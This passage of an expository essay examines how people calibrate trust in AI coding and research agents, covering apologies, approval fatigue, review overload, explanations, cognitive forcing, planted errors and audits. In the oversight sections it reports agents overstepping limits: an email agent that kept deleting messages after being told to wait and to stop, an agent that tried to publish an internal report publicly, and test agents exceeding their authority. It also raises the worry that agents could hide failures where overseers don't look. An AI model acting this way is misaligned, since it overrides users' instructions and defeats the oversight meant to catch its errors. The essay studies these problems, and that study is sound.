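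The models could also give a reason for apologising. When they gave "repair trust" as the reason after defecting against a cooperative partner, both players cooperated next in about 74% of Claude's games but only 23% of Mistral's.

Compensation should be more convincing than words because whoever offers it gives something up. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found it the most effective repair for a robot working with people. In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising model take on some of its partner's penalty points. After one-sided defection, apologies with compensation from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were followed by mutual cooperation, but those from Claude and Mistral were not. People would learn even less from compensation at work, since a coding agent that refunds customers is spending its company's money.

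No humans took part in these games, and willingness to cooperate is different from the ability to write correct code. The researchers also didn't assign the apologies at random, so the apologies may have had no influence on the next move. Still, the results suggest that the engineer can't tell from an apology alone whether her agent will behave differently. She would first have to compare its past apologies with the work that followed them, and the apologies would be of little use to her if she were already tracking its work that closely.

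### When more trust is worse

Researchers who study trust repair usually count a rise in trust as a success, but a rise improves calibration only if trust was too low before.

Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time, and an apology raises anyone's expectation by 5 points. A failure lowers the engineer's expectation from 95% to 88%, and the apology raises it to 93%. She now overestimates the agent by 8 points instead of 3. Her colleague reacts more strongly to the same failure, and his expectation drops to 70%. The apology raises it to 75%, so he underestimates the agent by 10 points instead of 15.

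Other reassuring text can have the same indiscriminate effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made 308 participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. These explanations supported answers rather than accounting for failures, but a fluent account of what went wrong could plausibly have the same effect. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, perhaps because both helped them spot the error.

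A message from an AI is evidence about its reliability only if the AI would probably have said something else had the facts been different. If an agent writes "Sorry, I've fixed it" whether or not it has fixed anything, the engineer learns nothing about the fix. If it also supplies a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, she can run the test to check the fix.

Repair can make calibration worse, so De Visser and colleagues, who proposed relationship equity, would use it when people trust a robot too little and use "dampening" when they trust it too much. Webb and Hunt (2026) explain in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that dampening can be a timely warning that a task may be too hard for the robot. Under this scheme, the agent would apologise to the engineer's colleague but remind the engineer how often it is wrong.

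This answers the objection in principle, but it requires knowing both how much each person trusts the AI and how much they should. Webb and Hunt would estimate trust from behaviour, such as how often people delegate tasks to a robot or override it. They also describe an experiment with 22 people in which changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements matched those of the robot they used most. Such signs might show how much people trust a robot, but not whether they are right to. If an operator overrides a robot less often, the robot may have improved, or the operator may have stopped paying attention. A company that sells an agent may also be keener for it to apologise than to warn customers about itself.

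Webb and Hunt argue for a different goal, which they call "satisficing" trust, meaning that a team needs only enough trust for the task it faces at the time. When trust falls short, the team can try to raise it, or it can give people more control over the robot so that the task requires less trust. In their examples, a slow rover could map an empty building on its own, but a person would take more control of an unreliable drone near civilians.

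Trust sufficient for a task may not be calibrated to a robot's ability. If people distrust the robot because it is bad at the task, raising their trust to the level the task requires will make them rely on it too much. A team under pressure to finish could easily make this mistake, since low trust looks like the obstacle. The team can avoid the problem by reducing how much trust the task requires.

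On the earlier figures, the engineer should merge payment changes without reading them only once she expects the agent to get at least 99.2% of them right. If the double charge has left her expecting 90%, and that estimate carries the weight of 30 observations, she would need to see about 330 correct payment changes in a row to reach the threshold. An apology can't substitute for them. In the meantime, she can keep using the agent for payments if she reviews every change before release.

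## What happens to oversight in operational and scientific work?

Reviewing 330 payment changes in a row could take the engineer months, and experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether she would keep reviewing them all. Companies that sell AI agents have more relevant records, because they can compare how people supervise an agent in their first few sessions with how they supervise it after several hundred.

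### Approvals and interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's first large study, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each action by default. The study was published in February 2026 and is available in a repost, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of their sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

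This could mean that people learn to supervise an agent better with less effort. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* leans towards this reading, and reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. For example, an engineer might check only the riskiest fifth of her agent's changes.

The same numbers also fit growing complacency, because users can stop an agent by refusing to approve an action as well as by interrupting it. An experienced user may therefore interrupt more often than a newcomer but step in much less overall. Suppose the agent takes ten actions per turn for 100 turns. A newcomer who reviews each action by hand, refuses 3% of the 1,000 actions and interrupts five turns steps in 35 times. An experienced user who has turned approvals off and interrupts nine turns steps in nine times.

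People may also have had good reasons to relax. If their later sessions ran on better models, they should have trusted the agent more. According to the study reposted by The Greek Courier, part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. Some of it could also come from people leaving. If 20 of 100 new users always use automatic approval, and 50 of the other 80 stop using the agent, the share who always use automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without any remaining user changing their behaviour.

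The study suggests that people give AI models less freedom than the models can handle. It bases this partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that a model could complete tasks that would take a person about five hours. But METR measures the length of task a model completes half the time, which is weak evidence of how often an agent does damage along the way.

To tell whether users are supervising better or becoming complacent, researchers would need to follow the same users on similar tasks with the same model, then check a sample of sessions for wrong actions by the agent. If the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, nine interruptions might stop nine errors or none. Users who had become better supervisors would stop as many wrong actions as before while looking at fewer actions.

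### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Users can have a high approval rate even if they read every command. If 97% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual actions, which is stronger evidence of inattention, although people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

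Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisably dangerous.

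The figure of 13.6% may be lower than it would be among engineers at work, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and Anthropic was building a case for replacing manual approval with the automated check. The decline over a session could also partly reflect a change in which testers remained, since people who click through requests quickly will reach their fiftieth sooner than people who read them.

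Some of the decline probably reflects real changes in attention, but the experiment can't show whether the testers got tired or came to trust the agent, since either would make people approve more. A rest should help tired people, whereas people who have come to trust the agent might need to see it fail.

Fifty harmless requests don't justify so much trust. Suppose reading a request takes five seconds and a dangerous command destroys eight hours of work. Reading every request then saves time overall if more than one command in 5,760 is dangerous, assuming the reader always recognises the danger. As the earlier table showed, 50 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%, which is far above that threshold.

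Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, though, and those working on riskier systems may have preferred manual approval.

New sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default since 14 August 2026. An increase in automatic approval after that date won't by itself show that people trust the agent more.

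### More work than people can review

People may also check less because they have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.

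| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. Humans reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

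The median size of the pull requests also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

The company had more code than its reviewers could read, and it sent some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. Trust in the AI doesn't seem to have made reviewers less careful. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments after the target was in place. A reviewer could therefore truthfully report the same trust in AI as a year earlier even though her team relied on it far more.

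The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because serious faults should have started to reach the product if only human reviewers had been catching them. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught them, or the comments that disappeared had mostly been about style.

Developers revert a change only when they notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change. Counting reverts therefore misses bugs that developers repair in other ways, code that becomes harder to maintain, and faults that haven't yet caused trouble. Even if the share of pull requests that are reverted stayed constant, three times as many pull requests would mean about three times as many reverts. He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality.

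*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, so agents can't explain all of the missing reviews.

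*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. If these contributors know the code less well, their changes should get more scrutiny, though they may also have been making simpler changes.

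The same problem is reaching people who don't write software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

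Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to an idea central to safety research since the 1980s, that automation changes people's work instead of just reducing it. He notes that the agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. An organisation that treats this waiting as waste will press people to answer faster, although they may need some of that time to think.

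### Faults that a good record doesn't reveal

A long run of successes puts an upper limit on an AI's failure rate, but only in situations like those it has already met. Some faults appear only when something unusual happens. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check stopped it.

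Suppose one in 500 uploads to the internal drive fails, and the agent tries to publish the file after half of those failures. It makes this mistake once in 1,000 uploads, so it has a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 without a leak. But the successful uploads don't show what the agent does when an upload fails. If the drive goes down for a day, the agent will try to publish about half of that day's files.

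Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she had used an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. On 23 February 2026, she pointed it at her real email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. The agent started deleting messages anyway. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her computer to end it.

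Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the test one, and the agent appears to have lost her instruction while compressing the mail to fit into the model's working memory. Its weeks of success were evidence that it could handle a small inbox, but not of what it would do when its memory filled up. Yue caught the error quickly because she was watching and deletion is easy to see. If the agent had filed important messages in the wrong folders instead, she might have gone on trusting it for weeks.

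The agent's mistake also differed in kind from giving bad advice about which emails to delete. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had misbehaved, some by doing things their instructions didn't allow. An agent can overstep its instructions while performing its task well, so a record of correct answers is weak evidence that it will stay within its limits.

An organisation could keep a separate record of how often an agent oversteps, but ordinary work may give the agent few chances to do so. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests in which agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate in everyday work may be lower, since tests may present more opportunities to overstep. But the result suggests that people could see a long run of good work from an agent that oversteps quite readily when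 it has the opportunity.

### Does using an AI wear down the skill to oversee it?

To catch an unfamiliar fault, a person has to pay attention and know the work well enough to recognise that something is wrong. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI agents wears down this ability.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. Operators who take over only in emergencies therefore have to handle the hardest situations with little practice.

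Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Since the agent does most of the work, people also get less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives. Experienced people are losing these skills, and beginners may never develop them.

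Poor oversight could then affect the AI itself, because developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If a tired person approves whatever sounds fluent, the developer may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. For example, if a developer treated every approval as proof of good work, 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have counted as good. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which parts of its work people tend not to inspect, and hide its failures there.

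The evidence for lapses of attention is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling, self-reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay result could just mean that people think less about an essay while the model is helping them. It doesn't show that they would be worse at writing or judging one a year later.

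"Oversight degrades the overseer" also conflates delegating work with overseeing it, though the two could have opposite effects. An engineer who delegates her programming gets less practice at writing code, but if she reads her agent's changes closely, she gets more practice at reading it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers got better at fixing hidden faults after they saw what they had missed. Overseeing an AI can therefore teach people something, at least when they find out whether they were right.

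That experiment also supports part of the argument, though, because advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden faults than beginners did. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If people need to have written a lot of code before they can review it well, a company that automates most of its programming may eventually run short of good reviewers. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns of the same dilemma and says that organisations will have to invest deliberately in maintaining the expertise of the people who oversee AI.

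Skill loss can also make checking less worthwhile, even if trust in the AI stays the same. In the earlier example, checking a web form was worthwhile if the agent's error rate was above 8.3%, assuming the engineer would spot 75% of errors. If she spots only half, the threshold rises to 12.5%. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, she would then be right to stop checking web forms, but she would get less practice and might become worse at spotting errors elsewhere.

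Some people think the effects are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is a reasonable worry, but people adapt fastest when they get prompt feedback, so whether they can keep up probably depends on the job.

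Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and records of what agents do will solve the problem. But they argue that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can themselves increase unjustified trust. Better explanations and records also can't prevent people from getting tired after hours of approving requests.

The third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that they won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences is a poor way to build them if the humans are no longer judging carefully.

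Anthropic's experiment suggests that another machine might oversee an agent better than a person can. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it had missed. But the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, and the check was designed to catch dangerous commands. The experiment can't show whether a person or a machine would be better at noticing that an agent was solving the wrong problem.

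### How quickly scientists find out

Scientists also have to decide how far to trust an AI's work, but how soon they learn whether it was right depends heavily on their field. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall contrasts a mathematical proof, which researchers can check against formal rules, with a prediction of what a protein does, which they have to test in a living system. Code and data analysis fall somewhere in between.

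| | Machine-checked proof | Code and data analysis | Laboratory finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wait for an answer | Seconds to hours | Minutes for a crash or failed test, but months or forever for a poor choice of method | Weeks to years |
| What a good result shows | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | The program runs and passes its tests | The data support the hypothesis |
| What can still be wrong | The formal statement may not say what the mathematician meant | The method or the data may not suit the question | The result may be due to chance or a faulty experiment |

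Mathematicians can use a program called a proof assistant to check each step of a proof that an AI has written in a formal language. The program rejects a proof with a gap in it, however confident the AI sounded, so the mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning. She still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because if the AI translated it wrongly, the program will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The theorem may also be true even if the program rejects the AI's proof.

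In data analysis, a program can run without errors and still rest on a questionable decision, such as which cases to leave out. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with that option 86% of the time.

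If each decision had two options, expert analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time by chance. We would expect a rate of 86% if 72% of the analysts followed the agent and the other 28% ignored it. This means the analysts were making fewer of the decisions than they may have thought, though it isn't necessarily overreliance, because decisions like these often have more than one reasonable answer. If many research groups use the same agent, its preferences could also appear in all their studies, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

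Laboratory results take longer to arrive and are harder to interpret. Suppose a biologist thinks an AI's hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. Her experiment will detect a real effect 80% of the time, and will report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the result is positive, the chance the AI was right rises to 94%. If it is negative, there is still a 17% chance the AI was right and the experiment missed the effect.

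She also gets few results to learn from. If she tests one hypothesis a month and all twelve in a year turn out well, the AI could still be wrong up to about 22% of the time, by the usual 95% bound. By then, she may be using a different model. A mathematician who checks 1,000 proofs in a year and finds no errors could lower the bound to 0.3%, and could start a new record within days of a model update.

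### How far scientists trust AI collaborators

Scientists seem to spend a fair amount of time checking AI output. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. The survey can't show whether that is enough checking, and frequent AI users may be overrepresented because the researchers recruited through online panels.

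OpenAI's records give some idea of where scientists direct their attention. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

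This looks like sensible supervision, since the scientists paid more attention where errors were probably harder to avoid. But a follow-up question may not be a good check, especially if they only ask the AI to review its own work. The records also leave out anything they checked in a laboratory, in a library or with a colleague.

People can work closely with an AI and still not fully trust it. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment of published research with an AI assistant. Afterwards, 69% said they partly trusted the AI, 31% said they didn't, and nobody said they trusted it fully. All of them thought it had at least doubled their speed. They had added most of the final report's content themselves, and reported that the AI had trouble combining numerical ranges from different sources.

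The participants' partial trust may have been well calibrated, because they knew the subject and could name a specific weakness. However, the percentages are consistent with a group of only 13 people, and 31% agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking. The true figure could be higher, because people may not notice this kind of influence.

Even careful scientists can't check hypotheses they don't have time to test. Hall reports that 41% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

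A backlog also makes an AI's record harder to interpret, because scientists don't choose at random which hypotheses to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that experiments are expensive and that scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect a finding. Suppose an AI proposes 100 hypotheses, 20 of which are true. A biologist tests the 20 that look most promising, and 10 turn out to be true.

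The AI now appears to be right half the time, but only 10 of the 80 untested hypotheses (12.5%) are true. Much of the success came from the biologist's choice of what to test. If the laboratory looked only at its results and stopped having her select which of the AI's hypotheses to test, its success rate would fall from 50% to about 20%.

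## What keeps trust in line with the AI's reliability?

Most ways of keeping trust accurate take time away from the work itself, and several help less than one would hope. For example, a biologist who wants to know how good an AI's hypotheses are, and not just how well she chooses among them, has to test some picked at random. That means spending weeks in the laboratory on ideas she expects to fail.

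### Feedback on the AI's own answers

The obvious way to keep trust in line with the AI's reliability is to tell people soon after each task whether the AI was right. Telling them only whether the team succeeded isn't enough, because a team can succeed 95% of the time with an AI that is right only 80% of the time. An engineer's company could save each change as her coding agent first wrote it, and later show her how many of those first versions were faulty.

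An experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows how much difference feedback can make. Students discussed five questions with a chatbot. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about, it always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students it talked out of their right answer.

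| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, two thirds of the students who had learned to trust a good adviser accepted its first mistake. Feedback can bring a person's overall trust into line with an AI's record without indicating that the next answer is an exception.

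Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback with explanations. They asked 1,511 people to predict how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise their own. Some participants also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned what each couple had actually done. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

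weight of advice = (final prediction − initial prediction) / (AI's prediction − initial prediction)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its prediction. Feedback raised the weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both of the paper's experiments, while the charts had no reliable effect. But feedback significantly improved people's accuracy in only one experiment, and that improvement was smaller than the increase in trust.

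Part of the reason is that feedback also made people more erratic. The share of revisions that went beyond the AI's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Going slightly beyond the prediction did no harm on average, but moving away from it did, and people tended to move away after following advice that had turned out badly. A single bad outcome meant little, because the AI was right about 79% of the time. A running tally, such as "right on 79 of the last 100", might work better than a series of individual outcomes, though Ahn and colleagues didn't test one.

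Feedback is also slow or missing in much real work. People who get little feedback judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, according to research by Lu and Yin that Ahn and colleagues cite. Agreement is a poor guide to an AI's reliability for an engineer who overlooks the same bugs as her agent, since the two will agree most of the time.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers can also use confidence scores to try to show people which answers to doubt before the outcome is known. A score of 90% is accurate if about 90% of the answers with that score are right. *Learning to Trust* points out that inaccurate scores can make people rely on the AI too much or too little. Even an accurate score helps only someone who can do better than the AI when the score is low. This may be why Zhang and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that confidence displays can calibrate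 trust without improving a team's performance. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, reports that confidence levels helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong.

Explanations keep trust in line with the AI's reliability on some tasks but not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on six out of ten questions, and each group had 20 people.

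| Task | What people saw besides the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

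On the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Even then, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. On the visual puzzles, the differences between types of support weren't statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 27 people, adding explanations to the AI's answers on such puzzles made people more confident but no more accurate.

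The effort of checking probably explains much of this. A reader can check a written argument against the text of a logic question line by line, but checking an explanation of a visual puzzle may take as long as solving the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also fits this, since partial explanations reduced overreliance when people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, but full explanations reduced it more. An engineer should therefore get more from a short test she can run than from three paragraphs on why the agent's code is correct.

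Giving more detail about an AI's advice can also help mainly when the advice is right, which is when people need the help least. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), breaking an AI's advice into its parts changed what people did when the AI was right, but made no detectable difference when it was wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in sentences written by an AI, with help from a second AI that searched the web. When this assistant showed its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, people relied on it too much, despite repeated warnings that it could be wrong. They did better when it showed only search results and quotations, with accuracy rising from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and not falling on the others. But the benefit disappeared in a later round, when the fact-checkers had more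 practice. In that round, showing them everything made them less accurate than giving them no help.

The same paper also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. People judged the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict stood on the rest. With the quotations to help them, this combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But by the paper's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident.

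### Judging first

People who see an AI's answer before thinking about the problem may only check whether it looks reasonable. Designers have tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an answer.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. One forcing design made people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

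When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time under these designs, compared with 64% when they saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same pictures right, so the designs only partly offset the harm from wrong suggestions. Over all the pictures, the designs didn't significantly change accuracy, presumably because people also rejected more good suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than waiting.

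Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists recorded their own estimates first, but their final estimates still shifted towards the AI's advice, whether or not this made them more accurate. The shift was larger under time pressure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate first, but leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or just make them hold more firmly to their own mistakes.

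*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying work with an agent. In the experiment, 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither. Yet participants found the questions about changes more helpful than the questions about assumptions.

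Forcing may not last in everyday products. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's participants disliked it, and people tend to abandon demanding systems, though professionals making high-stakes decisions may put up with more.

An organisation can also keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. In their procedure, a person and an AI answer independently, and a second person decides whenever they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. When correct advice contradicted what people already thought, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who hadn't seen the advice agreed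 with the AI 71% of the time.

The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI is wrong, the procedure is also about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, so it would be a poor choice where one missed error does far more harm than several unnecessary corrections.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is more practical for a diagnosis than for a program, because an engineer who wrote every change herself before looking at her agent's version wouldn't need the agent. She could still take a few minutes before reading the code to write down what the change must do and two or three ways it could go wrong, which would give her specific things to test.

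### Known failures and planted errors

People can learn what an AI's mistakes look like before they meet one at work. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) summarises research from 2003, which found that telling people about a system's limits and typical errors helped them calibrate their trust. Similarly, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more hidden faults after seeing which ones they had missed. But such training prepares people for old errors, and a new model may make different ones.

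Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. If an overseer misses them, the organisation can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked in much the same way, and testers approved most of the commands.

Planted errors make it possible to estimate the share of errors a person catches, which is otherwise very hard to measure. Say the engineer finds faults in 7.5% of the changes she checks. If she also catches 15 of 20 planted errors, she is probably spotting about 75% of the real ones, so the agent's true error rate is about 10% (7.5% divided by 0.75). Because 20 is a small sample, her detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 8% and 15%. That range is still a much better estimate than 7.5%, which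 assumes she catches every error.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because errors that are easier to spot will make her look more careful than she is. Planted errors can also distort the trust they are supposed to correct. If an agent gets 2% of changes wrong and her company plants errors in another 5%, the agent will seem to fail 7% of the time unless someone tells her afterwards which errors were planted. Before release, the company also has to remove every planted error she misses.

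### Random audits

An audit is a thorough check of a sample of an AI's work. If the AI's error rate is f, and the auditor catches a share d of the errors she looks at, the chance that n checks turn up nothing is:

chance of finding no error = (1 − f × d)^n

If an AI makes errors 1% of the time and an auditor catches every error she checks, the chance that she finds none in n checks is 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs to bring this down to 5%, which takes 299 checks. If she catches only 75% of errors, the chance of finding none becomes 0.9925^n and she needs 398 checks. The last column uses a catch rate of 39%, the share of silent faults that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed.

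| True error rate | Checks needed if she catches every error | If she catches 75% | If she catches 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 39 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 79 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 398 | 767 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,993 | 7,680 |

At 15 minutes each, 398 checks take about 100 hours. If the engineer merges 50 changes a week and audits one in ten, she will need about 80 weeks, and the model will probably have changed by then. Ten engineers who use the same version for the same kind of work could pool their audits and finish in about eight weeks. Pooling is probably the easiest improvement for most organisations, and it also helps keep colleagues from counting the same failure several times.

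An auditor who finds one error should check more work, because a single error doesn't prove that the error rate is 1%. Even if an agent is wrong only once in 1,000 changes, an auditor who checks 299 changes and judges each one correctly has a 26% chance of finding at least one error.

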